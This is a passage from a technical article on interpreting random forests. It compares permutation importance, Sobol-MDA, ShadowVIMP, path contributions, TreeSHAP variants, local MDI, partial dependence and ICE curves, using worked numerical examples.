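Nicodemus and colleagues question whether the higher scores of correlated variables are a bias. They repeated the simulation with 500 datasets of 2,000 cases and forests of 5,000 trees. The correlated variable with a weight of zero has a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome, because it closely follows three variables that do have an effect. A variable with a weight of −5 that is uncorrelated with the other predictors has a correlation of only −0.36 with the outcome. At the root of a tree, before any other variable has been used, the variable with a weight of zero is therefore the better predictor. They conclude that the forest's score lies between the results of regressing on each variable alone and regressing on all of them together.

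High scores for variables that are only correlated with a real influence can be helpful or misleading, depending on the purpose. Genetic markers that lie close together on a chromosome are usually correlated. If one of them causes a disease, high scores for its neighbours help researchers find the right region, which they can then study in detail. The same scores are misleading in a small study that tries to separate real influences from their correlates.

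When no variable affected the outcome, the correlated variables scored higher than the others by less than 0.014, which the researchers consider negligible. With larger trees than those of Strobl and colleagues, the conditional score was usually higher for the uncorrelated variables with strong effects than for the correlated ones, as expected from the calculation above. The conditional score was also so slow to compute that the researchers could use only 500 of the 2,000 cases and 500 trees.

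### What the forest score converges to

Popular programs compute permutation importance in different ways. scikit-learn shuffles a variable in separate test data and measures the error of the whole forest. Breiman's version measures the error of each tree on its out-of-bag cases. A third version, available in randomForestSRC, shuffles the variable separately for each tree but averages the trees' predictions before measuring the error.

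Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, worked out what these scores approach as the data grow ("MDA", for mean decrease accuracy, is another name for permutation importance). The first two approach the sum of three parts, shown here for age in the spending model:

| Part of the score | Age and income independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance lost if age is removed | 3,600 | 2,700 |
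| The same loss if age were independent of income | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| A term due to dependence between the variables | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 7,200 | 7,200 |

The total stays the same although age becomes easier to replace. Bénard and colleagues find no clear meaning for the third part, which can be very large when variables are correlated and also interact. The randomForestSRC version leaves out the second part, so its score for age is 3,600 in both columns.

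The programs differ even more on exact copies of a variable, which their theorem does not cover. If half the trees use only x₁ and the other half only x₂, each copy scores 50 with the scikit-learn method, 100 with Breiman's and 25 with the third.

Bénard and colleagues argue that only the first part matters if the aim is to find a small set of variables that predicts well. That part, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the total Sobol index, a standard measure in engineering. Their method, Sobol-MDA, estimates the index without refitting the forest. It sends each case down both branches at every split on the variable being measured, then predicts the average outcome of the training cases that reach exactly the same leaves.

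Tree 1 shows how this works for A. A case in which B holds follows both branches at the root and reaches the leaves for "A fails" and "both hold". The training cases that reach the same two leaves are all those in which B holds, and their average score is 40. If B fails, the average is 0. These are the best possible predictions without A. The squared error rises by 800, two thirds of the variance of the score.

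In one test, 200 variables formed five groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 within each group. Only one variable per group affected the outcome, and there were 1,000 cases. The table shows how often the five relevant variables took the top five places:

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sobol-MDA | 0.90 |
| randomForestSRC version | 0.33 |
| Breiman's version | 0 |
| Removing each variable and refitting | 0 |

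The last result is surprising because refitting estimates the same quantity as the Sobol-MDA. The researchers explain that the refitting method they tested splits the data several times, which makes its estimates too noisy. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that method than against refitting in general.

Another test combined correlation with interactions. Removing either of two variables with a correlation of 0.9 should leave another 7% of the variance unexplained, and removing either of two with a correlation of 0.6 should leave another 10%. The randomForestSRC version gave about 29% and 14%, reversing the order, while the Sobol-MDA gave 5% and 8%. Selecting variables with the Sobol-MDA also gave better sets on two real datasets, one about ozone and one about HIV. The Sobol-MDA's inventors made all these comparisons.

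### A test for distorted scores

Conditional shuffling and refitting take time, so it would help to know when the ordinary score is good enough. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test of how far a forest has to extrapolate. The test measures the average distance from each shuffled case to the training cases in the same leaves. If x₁ and x₂ are copies of each other, shuffling one can produce a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. This case shares leaves with training cases such as (1, 1) or (5, 5), which are far away.

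Shuffling even an independent variable produces some distance, so the program adds a random variable before training and uses it as a baseline. It then tests whether shuffling the variable of interest increases the distances more than shuffling the baseline does. A low p-value means the importance score may be unreliable.

Foote and Krizanc tried this on simulated datasets of 500 cases and eight variables. When two variables had a correlation of 0.75, their p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent variable was well above 0.5. The test also worked for the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated although each nearly determines the other. It did not clearly flag a group of variables with correlations of only 0.25, but their scores were barely inflated.

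In another simulation, six variables formed two correlated groups and two others were independent. Ordinary importance ranked the independent variables below everything except the baseline, while conditional importance ranked them first. The two scores measure different things, so this disagreement does not by itself prove that the ordinary score is wrong, although Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as the truth. The distances are more direct evidence, because they show that the model is predicting for unusual cases.

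The test fails when there are many variables, because all distances then become similar. With 50 to 150 cases, p-values for correlated variables rose as the number of variables increased from 10 to 250. For prostate cancer data with 630 genes, the researchers first combined the genes into seven groups and then tested the groups, so the resulting scores cannot show the importance of any single gene.

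### Choosing variables without too many false finds

A ranking by importance does not show how many of the variables are useful. Researchers often keep the top 15 or 20, but this rule selects variables even when none are related to the outcome. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off by comparing each variable's importance with that of its "shadow", a shuffled copy of the variable.

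An earlier method, Boruta, also adds shuffled copies of the variables to the data, but it shuffles each column separately. This destroys the correlations among the copies, so a correlated variable with slightly inflated scores is compared with a copy whose scores are not inflated. ShadowVIMP shuffles whole rows, so the copies, or shadows, lose their connection with the outcome but keep their correlations with one another. It grows many forests, reshuffling the shadows each time, and a variable's p-value is the share of its shadow's scores that equal or exceed the variable's median score.

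With 1,000 forests, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. This is too large for 5,000 variables, where a strict correction for the number of tests requires p-values below 0.00001. By default, the program therefore puts the scores of all the shadows on a common scale and pools them. It also discards unpromising variables in two preliminary rounds.

Müller and colleagues tested this with the twelve variables from the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, but shuffled the outcome so that none of them mattered. There were 100 datasets of 100 cases, and a correct method should select each variable about 5% of the time:

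| Method | Correlated variables selected | Uncorrelated variables selected |
|---|---|---|
| Boruta | 34–37% | 5–11% |
| rfvimptest, which shuffles and refits one variable at a time | 27–38% | 4–9% |
| ShadowVIMP | 3–8% | 2–8% |

An inflation that looks negligible as a score can thus produce many false finds when a method tests for it repeatedly.

A harder test had 5,000 variables and 100 cases. Thirty of the variables, in three correlated groups of ten, were related to the outcome. After correction for the number of tests, ShadowVIMP found 76% of these thirty variables, and 4.6% of its selections were false. Boruta, which has no such correction, found 70%, and 11.1% of its selections were false. In Alzheimer's disease data from 333 people, ShadowVIMP selected 16 of 130 variables with the strictest correction, 46 with a milder one and 60 with none.

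In the simulation with twelve variables, the outcome was unrelated to all twelve, so the simulation does not show how ShadowVIMP treats a variable that is useless in itself but correlated with useful ones. Such a variable would probably pass, because the correlation makes it predictive of the outcome.

### Which question each variant answers

The two copies, with a variance of 100 and a model that averages them, show how the questions differ:

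| Question | Method | Result for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| How much does this fitted model rely on the variable? | Ordinary shuffling | 50 |
| Does the variable contain information found in no other variable? | Conditional shuffling, refitting or Sobol-MDA | 0 |
| Does it predict the outcome better than chance? | ShadowVIMP | Selected |

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors in a factory. If the engineers want to know what happens when one sensor starts to send random values, ordinary shuffling is the right test. The strange combinations it creates are not a flaw here, since a broken sensor would produce them too. If the engineers want to save money by removing a sensor, they need the error of a model refitted without it. They should then recalculate the scores before removing another, because each copy scores zero only while the other remains.

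## Dividing one prediction among the variables

Permutation importance gives each variable one score for a whole dataset. A loan applicant with a high risk score wants to know how much of that particular score is due to their income and how much to their age. Dividing the prediction among the variables gives each one a contribution, which can be positive or negative. The contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a starting point, usually the average prediction.

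A linear model's prediction is easy to divide among its variables. Suppose the average person in the spending data is 50 and earns 1,500 a month, so the average prediction is 300 + 200 + 300 = 800. For the 40-year-old who earns 2,000, the model predicts 860. Being ten years younger than average takes off 40, and earning 500 more adds 100. We can count age or income first because the terms add up, but in a tree the order matters.

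### Credit along the path

The simplest method for trees follows a case from the root to its leaf. Each test changes the average outcome of the training cases that remain, and the method credits that change to the variable tested. Ando Saabas wrote a widely used program for this. It splits each prediction into a "bias" (the average at the root) and one contribution per variable, according to its PyPI download page, *Package for interpreting scikit-learn's tree based model predictions*. In *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method*, Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues (2013) developed the same idea for forests that predict categories, building on Kuz'min and colleagues' version for numerical outcomes.

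If both conditions hold in the two-condition example, the average in Tree 1 rises from 20 to 40 after the test of A and to 80 after the test of B. A gets 20 points and B gets 40. Tree 2 swaps the shares. For a forest, the method averages the contributions over the trees:

| Case | Score minus average | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | +60 | A +20, B +40 | A +40, B +20 | A +30, B +30 |
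| Only A holds | −20 | A +20, B −40 | A 0, B −20 | A +10, B −30 |
| Only B holds | −20 | A −20, B 0 | A −40, B +20 | A −30, B +10 |
| Neither holds | −20 | A −20, B 0 | A 0, B −20 | A −10, B −10 |

In a single tree, path contributions favour the lower splits, as impurity importance does, sometimes extremely. Suppose the score is 80 if ten independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition has a probability of one half. The average score is 0.08. For a case that meets all ten, the first test adds 0.08 points and the last adds 40, although the ten conditions play the same role. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, find this particularly troubling because a greedy algorithm tests the most useful variables first, so the variables that probably matter most get the least credit.

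### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to a similar problem in 1953, for players who earn a profit together and want to share it fairly. The players join one at a time, and each gets the amount they add to the profit. Since this amount depends on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

To apply this to a prediction, let the variables be the players and let v(S) be the average prediction when we know only the values of the variables in the set S. With n variables, the contribution of variable i is

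φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

When both conditions hold, v is 20 if we know neither value, 40 if we know one and 80 if we know both. A adds 20 if we learn it first and 40 if we learn it second, so its contribution is the average, 30. B's contribution is the same. When only B holds, learning that A fails lowers v from 20 to 0 if we learn it first and from 40 to 0 if we learn it second, so A's contribution is −30. Learning that B holds adds 20 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so B's contribution is +10.

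These are the averages in the table above, because each tree represents one of the two possible orders. Lundberg and colleagues prove that the match is exact for yes-or-no variables in an infinite forest of fully grown trees that choose their splits at random. Ordinary forests choose the best split, so some orders are more common than others. If B holds in 60% of cases and every tree tests A first, a case that meets both conditions gets path contributions of 24 for A and 32 for B, but its Shapley values are 32 for A and 24 for B.

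Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, list four properties that only the Shapley value combines:

- **Efficiency:** the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average.
- **Symmetry:** two variables that add the same amount to every set get the same contribution.
- **Null player:** a variable that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

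Path contributions are efficient too, but Tree 1 violates symmetry when it gives A 20 points and B 40.

The even split also seems natural to most people. Lundberg and colleagues showed Tree 1 to 34 people as a model of disease risk, with fever as A and cough as B, and asked them to divide the 60 points. Equal shares were the most common answer. Fewer people gave more to fever, the first test, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the path contributions do. In a follow-up with 33 people, the typical answers matched the Shapley values in all twelve simple cases. Both studies used models with only two variables, so they are weak evidence about whether people understand contributions from a real forest.

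An even split can hide an interaction. When both conditions hold, A and B each add 20 points to the average on their own, and another 20 appear only because they occur together. Shapley interaction values keep these parts separate, while the ordinary Shapley value gives half of the joint part to each variable. This also explains the +10 for B when only B holds. B's own effect is +20, but the joint part is −20 because a high score needs both conditions. B gets half of that, −10, which leaves +10.

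### When a model relies more on a variable

Lundberg and colleagues' main argument against path contributions is that they can fall when a variable becomes more influential. Suppose the score in the two-condition example rises by 10 whenever B holds, so it is now 10 when only B holds and 90 when both do. B is now the better first cut, so the algorithm puts it at the root. The table compares B's scores before and after the change, starting from Tree 1:

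| Measure for B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Path contribution when both hold | 40 | 25 |
| Impurity importance | 800 | 625 |
| Shapley value when both hold | 30 | 35 |
| Average size of B's Shapley values over all cases | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 |

The first two measures fall because B has moved up the tree, even though the score now depends more on B. The Shapley value cannot fall in this case because it satisfies a condition that Lundberg and colleagues call consistency. If the model changes so that a variable adds at least as much to every set of other variables as before, that variable's contribution does not fall.

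The fourth row gives each variable's importance score, which is the average size of its contributions over all cases, ignoring their signs. A's average is still 20, so B now correctly ranks first.

This is a strong argument against comparing path contributions from a single tree. It matters less for a large forest whose trees test the variables in many orders. Lundberg and colleagues found that path contributions get closer to Shapley values as the number of trees grows. The guarantee also depends on v(S), which software can calculate in several ways.

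### How TreeSHAP works

Applying the formula directly requires v(S) for every set of variables, and 100 variables have about 10³⁰ sets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets the same result for trees without listing the sets. (SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations".)

A program can estimate v(S) for a single set S by walking down the tree. If a node tests a variable in S, the program follows the branch that matches the case. If not, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. In Tree 1, if only B's value is known and B holds, the program gives half the weight to the leaf with 0 and half to the second node, which leads to 80, so the estimate is 40.

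TreeSHAP sends all the sets down the tree together:

1. At each node, the sets that contain the tested variable follow the case's own branch. The others go down both branches, with weights as before.
2. The algorithm keeps a separate total for each size of set, because the Shapley formula gives different weights to sets of different sizes.
3. If a path tests the same variable twice, the algorithm first undoes that variable's earlier effect on the totals, so that it counts as one player.
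4. At each leaf, the algorithm works out how much more weight the leaf gets when a given variable is known than when it is not. It multiplies the difference by the leaf's value and adds the result to that variable's contribution.

Only variables on the path to a leaf can affect the weight of that leaf, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. For T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, the computing time is proportional to T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 variables in 0.08 seconds. They estimate that, for their experiments on a kidney disease model with 333 variables, random sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce accurate contributions.

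By linearity, the contributions for a forest that averages its trees' outputs are the averages of those for its trees. This shortcut fails for a majority vote, the hard case in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*

### What it means for a variable to be absent

A tree always needs a value for every variable it tests, so v(S) depends on what we put in place of the values we pretend not to know. Suppose a model simply predicts x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ that the model ignores. The average of both is 50, and in the case to be explained both are 70. The two main options divide the 20 points differently:

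| If we know only x₂ | v(x₂) | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation: average over cases with the same x₂ | 70 | +10 | +10 |
| Intervention: draw x₁ at random, whatever x₂ is | 50 | +20 | 0 |

Conditional expectations give x₂ half the credit because it reveals x₁, just as LMG gives a share of the explained variance to a variable with a weight of zero. Interventions give a variable credit only if changing it can change the output. An auditor therefore needs interventions to find out whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex, but conditional expectations to find out whether sex helps to predict the model's output, perhaps through income or occupation. But interventions, like shuffling, create combinations of values that never occur.

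The usual version of TreeSHAP does neither exactly. Software guides call it path-dependent, because it fills in unknown values using the shares of training cases at each node. Those shares reflect correlations with variables tested higher up on the same path, but not with variables tested lower down. In the example with the copy, x₂ gets no credit if the tree never tests it, which is also the result with an intervention. If the variables are independent, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same contributions for Tree 1 and Tree 2.

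This changes if A and B are correlated. Suppose each condition still holds in half of all cases, but both hold in 40%, neither holds in another 40%, and exactly one holds in the remaining 20%. The average score is then 32, which leaves 48 points to divide when both hold:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectations, either tree | +24 | +24 |
| Interventions, either tree | +24 | +24 |
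| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, Tree 1 | +36 | +12 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, Tree 2 | +12 | +36 |

In Tree 1, if we know only that A holds, the algorithm follows that branch to the second node, where B holds for 80% of the training cases. Its estimate is 64, which is the correct conditional expectation. If we know only that B holds, the algorithm weights the two branches at the root equally, because half the training cases go each way, and its estimate is 40. This ignores the fact that A holds in 80% of the cases where B does. A therefore appears more informative than B only because the tree tests A first.

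So the method meant to remove the effect of the order of the tests can bring it back. The path contributions in Tree 1, 32 for A and 16 for B, are more even than the method's. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that path-dependent TreeSHAP can explain equivalent trees differently, but report that it is still the most widely used version because it is fast. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the path-dependent version disagrees with the interventional one whenever variables are correlated. A forest with many different trees would average out some of the effect of order, but not if one variable is at the root of nearly all of them.

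With interventions, the user also has to choose where the replacement values come from. Baseline SHAP takes them all from a single reference case. Background SHAP uses many reference cases and averages the results. These are the contributions in the original example when both conditions hold:

| Reference case | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither holds | +40 | +40 |
| Only A holds | 0 | +80 |
| Only B holds | +80 | 0 |
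| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four | +30 | +30 |

Each row makes a different comparison. When the comparison is with a person who meets only condition B, the whole difference of 80 is due to A. Nadel and Wettenstein call Background SHAP the most accurate of the common versions, but it is accurate only for comparisons with the group the user chose. A rejected applicant might learn more from a comparison with approved applicants than from one with everybody.

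### Faster algorithms

Background SHAP used to be slow because Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm compares every case with every reference case. A 2023 algorithm, PLTreeSHAP, avoided this by processing the two groups separately. Nadel and Wettenstein's program, WOODELF, also does this, and turns each leaf into a logical rule. In their example, a case reaches a leaf with the value 4 only if its own age is combined with the reference case's blood sugar. Starting from the reference case's values, if the case's own age is substituted first, it adds 4 points, and substituting its blood sugar then removes them. If blood sugar is substituted first, neither substitution changes anything. Averaging the two orders, the leaf contributes +2 for age and −2 for blood sugar.

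Because all these rules have the same form, a computer can process them in large batches. With 3 million cases, 5 million reference cases and 127 variables, WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes.

Wettenstein and colleagues use a different method to speed up the path-dependent version. They treat each of the other variables as known with probability p. In Tree 1, when both conditions hold, learning A then adds 20 points if B is unknown and 40 if B is known, or 20 + 20p on average. The Shapley value is the average of this expression as p goes from 0 to 1, which is 30. With more variables the expression becomes a longer polynomial, but a standard technique called Gauss-Legendre quadrature can calculate its average exactly from its values at a few chosen points. Eight points are enough for paths with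 up to 16 different variables. In their experiments with deeper trees, the error was still no larger than ordinary rounding error.

On 12 benchmark models, this method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. It has been merged into XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

Some fast algorithms lose accuracy through rounding. Wettenstein and colleagues report this problem for Linear TreeSHAP, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) finds that an early version of that algorithm was even less stable. A simple test is to check efficiency, the requirement that contributions add up to the prediction minus the average. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) applies this test to several algorithms. It also shows that TreeSHAP can be slow on very deep trees, which is why people want alternatives. On five text datasets, with trees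 up to 100 levels deep, TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, while Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87.

A faster path-dependent algorithm still gives A 36 points in one tree and 12 in the other, so speed alone is not enough to decide which version of "absent" to use.

Shapley values can also divide R², as LMG does for linear regression. *qshap* (2026) does this for boosted trees. It is especially fast for CatBoost, a program whose trees use the same test at every node of a level. Two training cases in the same leaf of such a tree had the same result on every test, so *qshap* does the calculation only once per leaf. Dividing R² took less time than training the model.

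### Impurity importance as a Shapley value

Under ideal conditions, impurity importance is also a Shapley value. Antonio Sutera and four colleagues show this in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, starting from Louppe and colleagues' formula for infinitely many totally randomised trees and unlimited data. They define v(S) as the information that the variables in S provide about the outcome. The amount a variable adds to S is then the conditional information in Louppe's formula, which uses the same weights as Shapley's. The result requires categorical variables and a separate branch for each value, but it also holds for the Gini index and for variance. The average importance of 600 for each variable in the two-condition example is therefore a Shapley value.

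When the trees choose the best of several splits, the scores still add up to the total information and irrelevant variables still get zero, but symmetry and consistency can fail. In one example with two yes-or-no variables and two outcomes to predict, x₁ provides more information about the first outcome than about the second, both by itself (0.091 bits compared with 0.002) and once x₂ is known (0.269 compared with 0.243). Yet the importance of x₁ is lower for the first outcome (0.091) than for the second (0.243), because the best tree for the second outcome tests x₂ first.

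Sutera and colleagues also split impurity importance into scores for single cases, called local MDI. Like Saabas's method, local MDI follows a case's path through the tree, but it records how much each test reduces the impurity instead of how much it changes the average. In Tree 1, the impurity is the variance, which is 1,200 at the root. If A holds, the variance rises to 1,600, so A gets −400. If B also holds, it drops to 0, and B gets 1,600. If A fails, the variance drops from 1,200 to 0, and A gets 1,200. Averaged over all cases, the scores are 400 for A and 800 for B, which are the usual impurity importances.

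The sign of local MDI therefore has a different meaning from the sign of a contribution. When A holds, its local MDI is negative because the outcome has become less certain, even though the predicted score has gone up. Averaged over both trees, each variable's local MDI is 600 whether both conditions hold or neither does, whereas its Shapley value is +30 when both hold and −10 when neither does.

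In practice, local MDI and TreeSHAP often rank the variables similarly. Sutera and colleagues compared them on six datasets, using totally randomised trees, and found average correlations between 0.88 and 1.00. For roughly 1–10% of the cases, depending on the dataset, the two sets of scores were unrelated. Local MDI has the advantage that it needs almost no extra computation, because a program can record the scores while it makes the prediction.

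### Local MDI+

Local MDI is as vulnerable to noise as ordinary impurity importance. Agarwal and colleagues' MDI+ addresses this weakness by treating a tree as a linear regression on its splits, and *Local MDI+* applies the same approach to single predictions. When both conditions hold, the terms for A and B in Tree 1's regression are 20 and 40, the same as their path contributions. Like MDI+, Local MDI+ also adds the original variables to the regression and penalizes large coefficients. It fits the regression to both the in-bag and out-of-bag cases. A variable's contribution is the sum of its terms, averaged over the trees.

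The researchers tested it on 12 public datasets against TreeSHAP, local MDI and LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to the predictions for random variations of a case. For each training case, they kept the values of only the highest-ranked variables and replaced the rest with averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered data and measured its accuracy on unaltered test cases. A good method should keep the values that help most. The table shows each method's average rank, where 1 is best:

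| Share of variables kept | Local MDI+ | LIME | TreeSHAP | Local MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.25 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| Top 20% | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| Top 30% | 1.00 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| Top 40% | 1.08 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 3.50 |

Selecting variables with Local MDI+ improved predictive performance by 10% on average. Its rankings were also the most stable across five forests that differed only in their random seeds.

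The researchers also repeated the simulation from the MDI+ study in which only six of 50 correlated variables affect a noisy outcome. When the correlation was strong, the three other methods ranked irrelevant, uncorrelated variables above the six that mattered. Local MDI+ ranked those six highest at every level of correlation tested, even 0.99.

Computing time depends on the forest. With 100 fully grown trees, Local MDI+ took 0.07 to 0.15 seconds per case on four datasets, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for TreeSHAP. When each leaf had to contain at least five cases, Local MDI+ took 1.7 to 4.8 times as long as TreeSHAP.

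These results show that Local MDI+ is good at finding variables that predict the outcome, but not that it describes the forest better. Its contributions add up to the predictions of the new regressions, which differ from the forest's. If a forest relies on a useless variable for some applicant, an accurate account of the forest has to include that variable, but including it lowers a method's score on the benchmark.

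Lundberg and colleagues used different tests to compare eight methods, and TreeSHAP did best. Most of their 21 measures check how hiding the variables with the highest or lowest contributions changes the original model's output or accuracy. They left out tests that train a new model because these can be misleading in some situations. Each method came first in its inventors' own comparison, but the two comparisons measure different things. TreeSHAP is better for explaining a forest's decision about an applicant, and Local MDI+ is better for finding out which variables matter for a patient's actual outcome.

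### Credit for variables the prediction does not need

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a more basic objection. They call a variable irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in none of the prediction's minimal sufficient reasons, and show that an irrelevant variable can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The objection applies to exact Shapley values of small functions, so it does not depend on how software computes the values.

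The two-condition example contains a mild case. When only B holds, the failure of A is the only minimal reason for the score of 0, so B is irrelevant, yet it gets +10. A reader might conclude that B is raising the score, although the score would also be 0 without B.

In Marques-Silva's example, a function of four yes-or-no variables gives an output of 0 for a particular case. There are two minimal reasons, the values of variables 1 and 2 and the values of variables 2 and 4:

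| Variable | In a minimal reason? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | yes | −0.333 |
| 3 | no | +0.083 |
| 4 | yes | 0 |

Variable 3 is in neither reason but gets more credit than variable 4, which is in one of them. Variable 4 gets zero credit because its effects cancel out. Learning variable 4 raises the average output from 0.125 to 0.25 if we already know variable 1, but lowers it from 0.125 to 0 if we know variable 2 instead.

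In a later example from Marques-Silva, a small regression tree with three variables predicts ½ for a case, and its average output is 13/16. Knowing variable 1 alone brings the average to ½, and learning the other two then changes nothing. But the Shapley value of variable 1 is 0, while variables 2 and 3 get −1/16 and −1/4. Variable 1 lowers the average if it comes first but raises it if variable 3 comes before it, and these changes add up to zero over all six orders.

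Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values give misleading information about importance. This is right if people use them to find out which values a prediction needs, or assume that a score of zero means no influence. But one can reply that Shapley values describe how the average output shifts as we learn the variables' values one by one. By that standard the +10 for B is correct, because someone who did not yet know about A would expect a higher score after learning that B holds. A sufficient reason does not show how far a prediction is from the average or which variables pushed it up or down.

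Marques-Silva describes ongoing efforts to combine the two approaches. One way is to keep Shapley's rule but set v(S) to 1 if the values in S are a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. In the example with four variables, variable 2 then gets 2/3, variables 1 and 4 get 1/6 each, and variable 3 gets zero. When only B holds in the two-condition example, A gets 1 and B gets 0. An irrelevant variable can no longer get credit, but the scores no longer show whether a variable raised or lowered the prediction, and they no longer add up to the 20 points between the prediction and the average.

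## Curves that show the direction and shape of an effect

A variable's contribution shows whether it raised or lowered a single prediction. An importance score covers the whole dataset but doesn't show the direction or shape of the variable's effect, so a variable that raises a risk and one that lowers it can get the same score. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists this among the limits of permutation importance.

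A simulation in *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), the paper that introduced gradient boosting, illustrates the problem. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus noise, with weights of −1, 2, −3, 4 and so on up to 10. The importance score was the square root of impurity importance, rescaled so that the top variable had 100. Over ten datasets, the variables with weights of 10, −9 and 8 had average scores of 100, 90 and 80. The ranking was correct every time, but it did not show that half of the variables lowered the outcome.

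### Partial dependence

In the same paper, Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot, which is now the most common effect curve. It answers the question of what the model would predict on average if every case had the same value x of one variable and kept its own values of the others:

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, otherᵢ)

Here otherᵢ stands for the remaining variables of case i. The program repeats the calculation for a range of values of x and joins the results into a curve.

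In the two-condition example, if A is false for everyone, every score is 0. If A is true for everyone, half the scores are 80 and half are 0, so the average is 40. The curve for A therefore rises from 0 to 40. It correctly shows that A raises the score, but the model never outputs 40, and A never adds 40 to anyone's score.

For trees, a program can use a shortcut that does not need the data. It makes the same weighted walk down the tree as path-dependent TreeSHAP, with x as the only known value. The height of the curve at x is the weighted average of the values in the leaves the walk reaches, and for a forest the program averages over the trees. According to scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, the library uses this method by default for the tree-based models that support it.

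The shortcut therefore has the same weakness as path-dependent TreeSHAP when variables are correlated. In the earlier example where both conditions hold in 40% of cases and neither holds in another 40%, direct averaging still gives a curve for A that rises from 0 to 40. The shortcut gives the same curve for Tree 2, but for Tree 1 its curve rises from 0 to 64.

The difference can be small in practice. The blog post *Partial Dependence Trees* compares the two methods on a small tree that predicts survival on the Titanic. For adult men, direct averaging gives a survival chance of 16.9% and the shortcut gives 16.4%. The post concludes that the shortcut computes the average among people who have the value in question. This is true of A in Tree 1 but not in general, and the post's own results for first-class passengers are the same with both methods.

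### One curve per case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the individual curves that partial dependence averages. Each one, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows how the prediction for one case changes as one variable changes and the others stay the same. In the two-condition example, the curve for A stays flat at 0 when B fails and jumps from 0 to 80 when B holds. The partial dependence curve averages the two, so it is wrong for both groups.

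Averaging can even make an effect disappear. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from the equation

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × (1 if x₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

where all three variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is −5 when x₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. Boosted trees learned this pattern, but the partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat because the two slopes cancelled out. The individual curves formed a cross.

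Importance scores would have shown that x₂ matters. With the true equation as the model, shuffling x₂ or x₃ raises the mean squared error by 16.7, while shuffling x₁ raises it by only 0.03. Yet only x₁ has a partial dependence curve that is not flat. A flat partial dependence curve is therefore no evidence that a variable is unimportant, and an important variable with a flat curve probably interacts with another one.

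Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in a random forest for Boston house prices. The averaged curve for the age of the homes in a neighbourhood was almost flat, with perhaps a slight decline. To make the individual curves easier to compare, they shifted each one to start at zero. Some rose and others fell, and the gap between them reached about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested a reason, since age tended to raise the predicted price where homes had more rooms than the median and lower it where they had fewer.

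With thousands of cases, the individual curves overlap too much to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) therefore measures how far the individual effects spread around their average and uses this spread to divide the cases into regions where the effects are more uniform. In the two-condition example, dividing the cases by B removes all of the spread, leaving a flat line in one region and a jump of 80 in the other.

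### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence and individual curves both use the model's predictions for invented cases, and when variables are correlated, some of these cases are impossible, as with shuffling. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrated the resulting error with 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂². A tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁. The curve included predictions for cases with a small x₁ and a large x₂, which did not occur in the data, and the tree greatly overestimated their outcomes.

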